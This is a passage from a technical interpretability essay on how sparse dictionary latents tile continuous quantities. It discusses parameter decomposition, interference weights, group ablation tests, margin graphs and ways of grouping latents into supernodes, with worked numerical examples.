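Parameter decomposition avoids tilings of activations by looking for mechanisms in the model's weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split the weights into components and explicitly aim for the shortest description of the components in use on each input. They train the components to add up to the original weights, to reproduce the model's output with only a few active at a time, and to be simple, as measured by the approximate total rank of each component's matrices.

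Rank is a useful measure of a smooth map's complexity. A linear map that takes its input from six dimensions has rank at most six, whether a dictionary covers those dimensions with ten latents or a thousand. Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models with small errors, but none of those models represents a quantity along a curve.

Later in 2025, stochastic parameter decomposition made the approach cheaper by building components from pieces of rank one. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe that method and extend it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. For each input, both methods estimate how necessary each piece is, as a number g from 0 to 1. They then multiply the piece by

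g + (1 − g)r

where r is also between 0 and 1. A necessary piece stays whole, while an unnecessary one can end up at any strength, and the output should barely change for any combination of values of r. The 2025 method draws r at random. The new one also uses an optimiser to search for the values that do the most damage, because training on random values alone left combinations that ruined the output.

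This requirement should discourage a split into tiles. Suppose a decomposition had 100 pieces, one for each of 100 stretches of a curve in six dimensions, with only the nearest few treated as necessary at each point. In six dimensions, the other pieces can't all be at right angles to the input, so most would still contribute something, and removing some combinations of them would change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues report less splitting than in transcoders. They also found that much of the splitting seen with the earlier method came from a training flaw that allowed negative multipliers.

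However, they had to restrict the search. An unrestricted search could keep every unnecessary piece with a small positive contribution and delete every one with a small negative contribution, so that harmless noise adds up to a large error. They therefore use the same values of r for all the inputs in a batch, which means the search can exploit only systematic faults.

Low rank also leaves part of the computation unexplained. In the modular addition model, the weights into and out of the neurons for one frequency each have a rank of about two, so they can be described very briefly. But the doubling happens in the ReLU between them, and rank doesn't measure that step or show that the neurons compute an integral. This case shows why it matters which kind of description should be short, a question Bushnaq and colleagues raise in their discussion.

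### Does the answer depend on the code?

The obvious objection to all these measures is that the result depends on the choice of code. In the rank calculation for ten tiles, 84 numbers at 8 bits each take 672 bits, fewer than the full table's 800. If the coordinates need 10 bits each to reproduce the weights accurately, they take 840 bits, more than the full table. Worse, someone could design a code after seeing the circuit and give the entire table a one-bit name.

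*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) appeals to the principle that any sufficiently powerful model of computation can simulate any other. Switching from one general programming language to another therefore lengthens a description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator. The translator's length is negligible for large amounts of data, but it could easily exceed the 72 bits for three waves. The guarantee also doesn't cover narrow codes such as edge lists, which can't express some regularities in a reasonable length.

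Researchers can choose the code before looking at the circuit, include every rule they use in the description length, and check whether a comparison still holds after reasonable changes to the code. The three-wave description of 100 tiles would pass this check, because even two or three times its length is far below 80,000 bits, but the saving from 100 numbers to 84 would not.

Another option is to avoid writing down a model at all. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes prequential coding, in which the receiver runs an agreed learning algorithm on the data so far and the sender transmits only the information that the algorithm fails to predict. Applied to a circuit, this method would need few bits for each of the dial's edges after the first few, while each capital would still need many. The result would depend on the choice of learning algorithm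 instead of on a format for rules, but it would come closer to measuring how quickly a reader could understand the circuit.

Human readers are harder to account for. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes description length as the objective for improving explanations and gives a condition under which a less complex representation guarantees a better one. It also acknowledges that standard complexity measures can allow for what a reader already believes, but are a poor model of people because they assume unlimited computing power. Three waves are a short description only for someone who can work out what they add up to. The integral in the modular addition model fits on one line, but Yip and colleagues call their approach highly labour-intensive and say it needs automated tools to be practical.

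## Grouping latents and testing the group

A researcher can replace a long list of edges with a short rule only if they know which edges belong together, and they can't tell this from a single weak edge. The edge may be one tile's contribution to a smooth map, a minor effect unrelated to its neighbours, or interference, which is an accidental connection between latents that share the residual stream.

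### Accidental connections

In their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues examined the largest virtual weights of a latent that promotes the names of games. Many of the strongest connections led to latents that were hard to interpret or had no clear link to games. They then sampled 1,000 latents and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined latents that were never active together. They call this suggestive, not conclusive, because the sample may lack the rare texts on which a connection matters.

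Toy models allow a firmer test because researchers know what the model is supposed to compute. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a small network to copy 100 quantities through a 20-dimensional layer. Copying requires only 100 connections, one from each quantity to itself, but the 20-dimensional layer creates weights between all 10,000 pairs. They also trained a second network from a different random seed. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

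A size cutoff doesn't always separate useful weights from interference. The two overlapped in size in a more realistic version with 128 quantities, 16 dimensions and a more complicated task. Olah and colleagues therefore also define a weight as interference if deleting it leaves the loss unchanged or improves it. They describe the whole note as preliminary and ask readers to hold its claims with low confidence.

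Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, applied this definition to a real but very small transformer, with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The model has about 331 million connections when written out as virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

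Testing weights one at a time can miss a connection that is tiled across many weights. In one comparison, Olah and colleagues counted a weight as real only if deleting it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. Suppose deleting a connection would raise the loss by 0.001, and the connection is split evenly into a hundred weights. If the weights' effects add up, deleting any one of them would raise the loss by only 0.00001, and the test would classify all of them as interference.

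### Three tests for a family of edges

A researcher who suspects that the latents tile the quantity can order them along it and test them as a group. The table gives the pattern to expect under each explanation.

| Explanation | Edge weights along the ordered latents | When the latents are active | Ablating the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of a smooth map | Change gradually | Together with the target, and on adjacent values | Large effect in one direction |
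| Interference | May also change gradually | Often never together with the target | Little effect, or a lower loss |
| Separate minor effects | No pattern | Each on its own kind of input | Many unrelated changes |

For the first test, the researcher can hide one latent's weight and predict it from its neighbours. If the dial latents fed the lamp directly, those centred on 20 and 40 would have weights of 0.22 and 0.44. Their average, 0.33, is the weight of the latent centred on 30. Nothing similar works for countries and capitals.

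Smooth weights don't rule out interference, though. The decoder directions of a tiling lie along a curve, so their dot products with any fixed encoder direction change gradually, even if that direction belongs to a latent unrelated to the quantity. If the curve is a flat circle, for instance, the weights always follow a cosine wave.

Turner and colleagues describe a latent that is active on line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive weights come from token positions. Position also reaches the latent through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. Their sum is roughly constant, so position hardly affects when the latent is active. A researcher who tested only one route could easily have concluded that the latent depends strongly on position.

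The second test asks whether the latents are active together. Ameisen and colleagues use a score for this that multiplies the virtual weight V from latent i to latent j by a ratio of averages over many tokens:

Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the two activations and E is the average. The score is zero for latents that are never active together, and it restores much of the edge weight that tiles lose through pooling. In the dial example, the edge from a tile to its counterpart has a virtual weight of 1 but a pooled average of only 0.11, which weighting by the target's activity raises to 0.67.

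When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the game latent's connections by this score, many more of the top-ranked ones made sense. But some connections with extremely small virtual weights also scored highly because their latents were often active together. The score also underrates inhibitory connections, because a latent that reliably switches another off is rarely active at the same time.

The third test, ablating the group, should include a comparison with random groups of the same size and individual strength, because unrelated latents can also have a larger combined effect than any one of them. Ten tiles that each raise an output by 0.02 raise it by 0.20 together, whereas ten unrelated latents of the same strength will typically have a combined effect of only about 0.06 (0.02 × √10) if their signs are random. The family's effect can exceed the sum of its members' separate effects if other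 latents normally compensate for a missing tile.

On a single prompt, only the active latents can have an effect, so the test should cover many values of the quantity. But over many prompts, removing ten country latents also does about ten times as much damage as removing one. Group ablation can therefore show that a family matters, but only the smoothness test distinguishes a family that represents a continuous quantity from one that represents a set of separate items, such as capitals.

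The researcher should also measure whether an intervention's effects continue past the first step to later latents and the output as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when attention is frozen, an intervention is almost guaranteed to confirm a direct edge between two latents, because that edge is a fixed linear effect.

Turner and colleagues in effect ran a very large group ablation by removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least estimated effect on the output, about 232 million. This raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. Most weak connections in this model are therefore negligible even in combination, which supports pruning them. But removing the next 15%, about 50 million weights, added another 0.06, so these weights matter together, although the experiment can't show whether they form families. The results might also differ for a dictionary that tiles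 many continuous quantities, because most of the units in this model are tokens, which are discrete.

### Moving a quantity changes which tiles are active

Ablating a single tile is a poor way to find out what it does. At a setting of 34, the dial latents centred on 30 and 40 have activations of 0.6 and 0.4. If a researcher switches off the first, the second still contributes 0.4 × 40 = 16, so the lamp is as bright as it normally is at a setting of 16, even though nothing in the model represented 16. The dial never produces this state, and a reader could mistake the result for evidence about low settings.

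Moving the quantity is more natural, but an attribution graph built at 34 contains only two of the dial latents. It can correctly predict the effect of a move to 38, which only changes their activations. A move to 74 should switch both off and switch on the latents centred on 70 and 80, which aren't in the graph. Because the graph includes only the latents that switch off, it predicts a dark lamp, when the lamp should be brighter than before.

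Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs omit inactive latents. Researchers can add these by hand if they already suspect which ones matter. For a different mechanism, they found candidates by collecting the latents active on prompts about either a known person, Michael Jordan, or an invented one, "Michael Batkin". The same approach suits a tiling, where researchers can build graphs at several settings and combine their latents.

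Active sets changed often in Li's study, which used SAEs that keep only the k highest-scoring latents. Li defines a latent's margin as the distance its score must move before the latent enters or leaves this selection.

Suppose an SAE keeps the two latents with the highest scores, and the top three scores are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.35. The second latent has a margin of 0.05 over the third. If an intervention lowers the second latent's score by 0.06, that latent drops out and its activation falls by 0.40, nearly seven times as much as its score. The third latent's activation rises from 0 to 0.35 although its score hasn't changed. In Li's five pairs of public SAEs, the activation of a latent that entered or left typically changed 5.7 to 10.1 times as much as its score.

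Li took one position from each of 512 held-out texts and multiplied the activation of each active latent in the earlier SAE by 0, 0.5 or 0.9. He compared the true change in the next SAE's activations with the predictions of two graphs. The standard graph keeps the original selection of active latents. His "margin graph" adds the predicted change to the scores of all latents, including inactive ones, and then selects again. The error is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a prediction of no change.

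| Intervention on one latent | Standard graph, median error | Margin graph, median error |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off, five pairs that keep k latents | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| Reduced by a tenth, same five pairs | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.005 to 0.01 |
| Switched off, one pair of ReLU SAEs | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The standard graph therefore works well for small changes, and for dictionaries that keep every positive score. It fails when a latent disappears completely and the dictionary replaces it with others. Most of the margin graph's improvement comes from selecting the active latents again. On the pair that Li examined most closely, a version that included inactive latents but applied the old cutoff to them had an error of 0.52 over all three interventions, compared with 0.03 for the margin graph.

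The margin graph's advantage over the standard graph shrinks when latents are switched off in groups. In SAEs that Li trained himself, the margin graph's error rose from 0.29 for two latents to 0.46 for 16, compared with 0.55 for the standard graph at 16. On one public pair, switching off all 16 active latents gave the margin graph a slightly larger error than the standard graph, 0.67 against 0.63. Averaging the derivatives along the path of the intervention and then selecting again reduced the error on that pair to at most 0.12, but took about five times as much computation per intervention.

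The margin graph was still worse at predicting the choice between singular and plural verbs. Its average error over 4,893 interventions was 0.29, compared with 0.15 for the standard graph and 0.24 for assuming no change. In the original model, a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess jump that swapping latents causes, but Li's test held that error fixed. The same could happen when a quantity moves from one tile to the next, so researchers need to check the original model's output as well as which latents switch on.

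### Supernodes

Once a family has passed such tests, a researcher can draw it as a supernode, a group of latents treated as one node. Ameisen and colleagues do this in most of their diagrams. In one example, the model has to complete the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group". Three latents are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. They form one group because all three have positive edges to the same later latents and only the word's first letter matters here.

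Ameisen and colleagues calculate the edge from a source group S to a target group T as a weighted average:

edge(T, S) = Σₜ xₜ (Σₛ Aₜₛ) / Σₜ xₜ

The sums run over the latents t in the target group and s in the source group. If we read Aₜₛ as the share of t's input that comes from s, and xₜ as the share of t's input that comes from outside its own group, the formula works as follows. Suppose the target group has two latents. The first gets 25% and 15% of its input from two source tiles and the rest from other latents outside its group, so x is 1. The second gets 10% from the source tiles but half its input from the first target latent, so x is 0.5. The edge is

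(1 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.30

A plain average would give 0.25. The second latent counts for less because it partly repeats what its own group already provides.

Unlike node and edge counts, the strength of this edge stays the same when a dictionary splits its source or target into equal tiles. If the source is split into K tiles, their shares add up to the original share, and if the target is split into K tiles, the average over them is unchanged. Grouping can therefore turn a hundred weak edges into one edge of the original strength.

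Opposite signs could still distort the result if the shares are unsigned. Ameisen and colleagues partly avoid this by choosing groups whose members affect later nodes in the same direction. They also prefer members that promote one another.

They group latents by hand because the right grouping depends on the claim they want to illustrate. Latents may belong together because they are active in similar contexts, have similar edges, or promote similar outputs. They tried clustering latents by their decoder vectors and by their connections in the graph, but no automatic method produced every grouping they needed. Clustering by decoder vectors would be especially unreliable for Haiku's count latents, because the vectors for distant counts can point in partly opposite directions.

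The effect of intervening on a group also depends on its size, so groups of different sizes may need interventions of different strengths. In the acronym example, the group that promotes D as the first letter has six latents, while the group that promotes A as the second letter has one. Reversing the single latent's activation barely changed the output, but multiplying it by −5 changed the output noticeably. Comparing the two groups only by reversing their activations would have made the smaller one seem almost irrelevant.

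### Automatic grouping

Two recent methods group latents by what activates them. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) represent each latent by the model states on which it is most active, giving more weight to stronger activations. The distance between two latents is the least total movement needed to turn one collection of states into the other. They then group nearby latents with a standard clustering method. To compare latents from different layers, they describe each token by its hidden states from all layers.

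They tested this on 200 circuits. A language model wrote a caption for half of each group's latents and then had to pick out a remaining member from among latents from other groups.

| Circuit | Model | Cao and colleagues | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 nodes in 5 groups | Gemma-2-2B | 60% | 58% |
| 50 nodes in 5 groups | GPT-2 small | 69% | 69% |
| 200 nodes in 20 groups | Gemma-2-2B | 64% | 62% |
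| 200 nodes in 20 groups | GPT-2 small | 74% | 72% |

The improvement is modest, but the method needs no human labels. For the small Gemma circuits, the closest competitor was a language model that grouped the latents itself, and the larger circuits didn't fit in that model's context window.

A second test is closer to continuous quantities. Cao and colleagues used latents that respond to sums of two digits, so a ten-by-ten grid shows exactly when each latent is active. Volunteers ranked the proposed matches for 100 latents without knowing which method had produced each one, and they ranked this method's matches substantially higher than the others. But matching two latents with the same pattern is easier than recognising a whole tiling, whose members are active on different values.

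Depending on the clustering method, the distance measure could keep the latents of a tiling together or split them up. In an idealised version of the dial, the distance between two tiles is the distance between their centres, so neighbours are 10 marks apart and the two end tiles are 90 apart. A method that links each latent to its nearest neighbour would join all ten in a chain, but one that requires every pair in a group to be close would split them into several groups.

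*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* instead measures how each latent responds to prompts that test particular concepts, then groups latents that respond in the same pattern. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a probe might mention Dallas or Texas in a new sentence. Across five circuits, the grouped latents had an average replacement score of 0.54 and a completeness score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 and 0.90 for the full graphs. These scores depend on which latents are included, not on how they are grouped, so they can't show that the groups are right.

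About 64% of the latents carried over when the prompt named a different city or person. The overlap was much higher in early layers than in late ones. English probes also failed on a French version of one prompt. For a tiling, the probes would have to vary the quantity itself, and the method would have to group latents that peak at 30, 40 and 50 as a series. Naming each latent after the token on which it peaks would give them three different names.

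### Grouping before pruning

Cao and colleagues group the nodes of circuits they have already selected, and researchers usually draw supernodes on pruned graphs. Grouping after pruning makes the graph easier to read, but it can't restore a tile that pruning has deleted. The order of grouping and pruning matters most when every tile falls below the pruning threshold.

The table shows how much of the mechanism's influence the final graph contains. It uses the earlier invented graph, in which five nodes each hold 0.12 of the influence and the mechanism holds the other 0.40, split equally among forty latents.

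| Rule | Prune, then group | Group, then prune |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold of 0.02 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Fixed number of 5 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Cumulative threshold of 80% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

If pruning comes before grouping, the first two rules leave no latents to group. The third leaves enough to form a tidy supernode, but with half the mechanism's true strength. Grouping first makes the mechanism the strongest node in the graph, so all three rules keep it.

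But grouping first can make noise look important. Forty unrelated latents of 0.01 each would add up to 0.40 as well, so careless grouping could push any large collection of weak latents above a threshold. Summing the signed edges into a given target reduces this risk, because unrelated contributions partly cancel. Forty contributions of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.06, while forty tiles that push in the same direction add up to 0.40.

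Groups that span several layers can cause a different kind of overcounting. If a quantity passes through tiles in five successive layers, and each layer carries 0.30 of the influence, adding the influence of all the tiles gives 1.50. The researcher should group each layer's tiles separately, or count only the influence that enters the group from outside.

Grouping an unpruned graph also takes more work, since the graph can have thousands of latent nodes even for a short prompt. A practical compromise would be to run the smoothness test only on quantities a researcher has reason to suspect, add up those families, and prune the rest as usual.

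### One node for the position on the curve

Even a perfect supernode only says that a family of tiles matters. A stronger remedy replaces the tiles with a node that holds the value they encode. If latent i has activation aᵢ and is centred on the value cᵢ, the value is

x = Σᵢ aᵢcᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢ

On the dial, the activations always add up to 1, so x is the weighted sum that gives the exact setting. Dividing by the total activation keeps x the same if both latents weaken by the same factor.

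The edge from this node to a later latent is then a function instead of a single number. For the lamp, the function is x/90. It gives a contribution of 0.38 at a setting of 34 and 0.82 at 74, so the graph can predict the effect of moving between these settings, which the graph of active tiles could not. For a curved relationship, a researcher would plot the tiles' total contribution at each value. The pruning rule can still use the contribution on the current prompt as the edge's score.

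The work on Haiku's line breaks supports this choice of unit, because replacing the average vector for one count with the average vector for another changed whether the model broke the line. But a single value is enough only when the model represents one value at a time. If the latents centred on 10 and 80 were both half active to represent uncertainty between the two counts, the formula would give 45, a value with no evidence for it.

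Turner and colleagues also conclude that removing bad edges isn't enough and that researchers probably need better units. Nearly half the virtual weights in their sample helped the model on average, many of them only slightly. They estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but that 99% of the benefit requires 13.6% of the weights, still about 45 million for a one-layer model. They note that the same model can have many connections in one set of coordinates and few in another.

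Some dictionaries are designed to learn better units directly. In the block-sparse dictionaries that Jerpelea and Ananthram tested, a whole curve can fit inside one block of directions. On a single prompt, the block's total contribution to a later latent is still one number, so the usual pruning rules apply. A general linear connection between two six-dimensional blocks takes 36 numbers, however many tiles an ordinary dictionary would have used. But a curve sometimes splits between two blocks, and the researcher would then have to group blocks instead of tiles.

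Ameisen and colleagues mention two other approaches for latents that are too specific. Nested dictionaries (Matryoshka SAEs) may let general and specific latents coexist, and "meta-SAEs" look for what the latents of an existing dictionary have in common. Neither is designed for curves, and a general latent that is active over a dial's whole range would still not show where the dial is set.

### What grouping costs

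Ameisen and colleagues describe grouping by hand as labour-intensive and likely to lose information. It also depends on judgement. One of their groups for Michael Jordan includes a latent that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to his name. They included it because it is active on the prompt and contributes to the same mechanism, but another researcher might reasonably leave it out. Because different members of a family are active on different prompts, a group made from one prompt's graph may also have no members in another's.

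A group can also hide distinctions that the model uses. Haiku has three latents for roughly the same range of character counts, and one of them is active mainly near the end of a line. Merging the three would simplify a graph of how the model counts, but could remove information needed to understand how it decides to break the line. A researcher can check this by changing the balance between members while keeping the group's total fixed. If the output changes, the total doesn't fully describe the group's effect.

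The coordinate takes the most work, because the researcher must know the variable before placing any latent on the curve. Arithmetic is the easiest case, because Ameisen and colleagues could run Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and plot exactly when each latent was active. Keeping only the latents active on at least ten of these sums also removed enough interference to make most of the remaining virtual weights understandable. When they had earlier labelled the same latents from ordinary text, they made many mistakes. They thought a latent for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was for any sum that ends in 5, and they confused latents that represent size with different degrees of precision. They expect such distinctions to be much harder to make for something like degrees of refusal, where no one can list all the inputs or put them in order beforehand.
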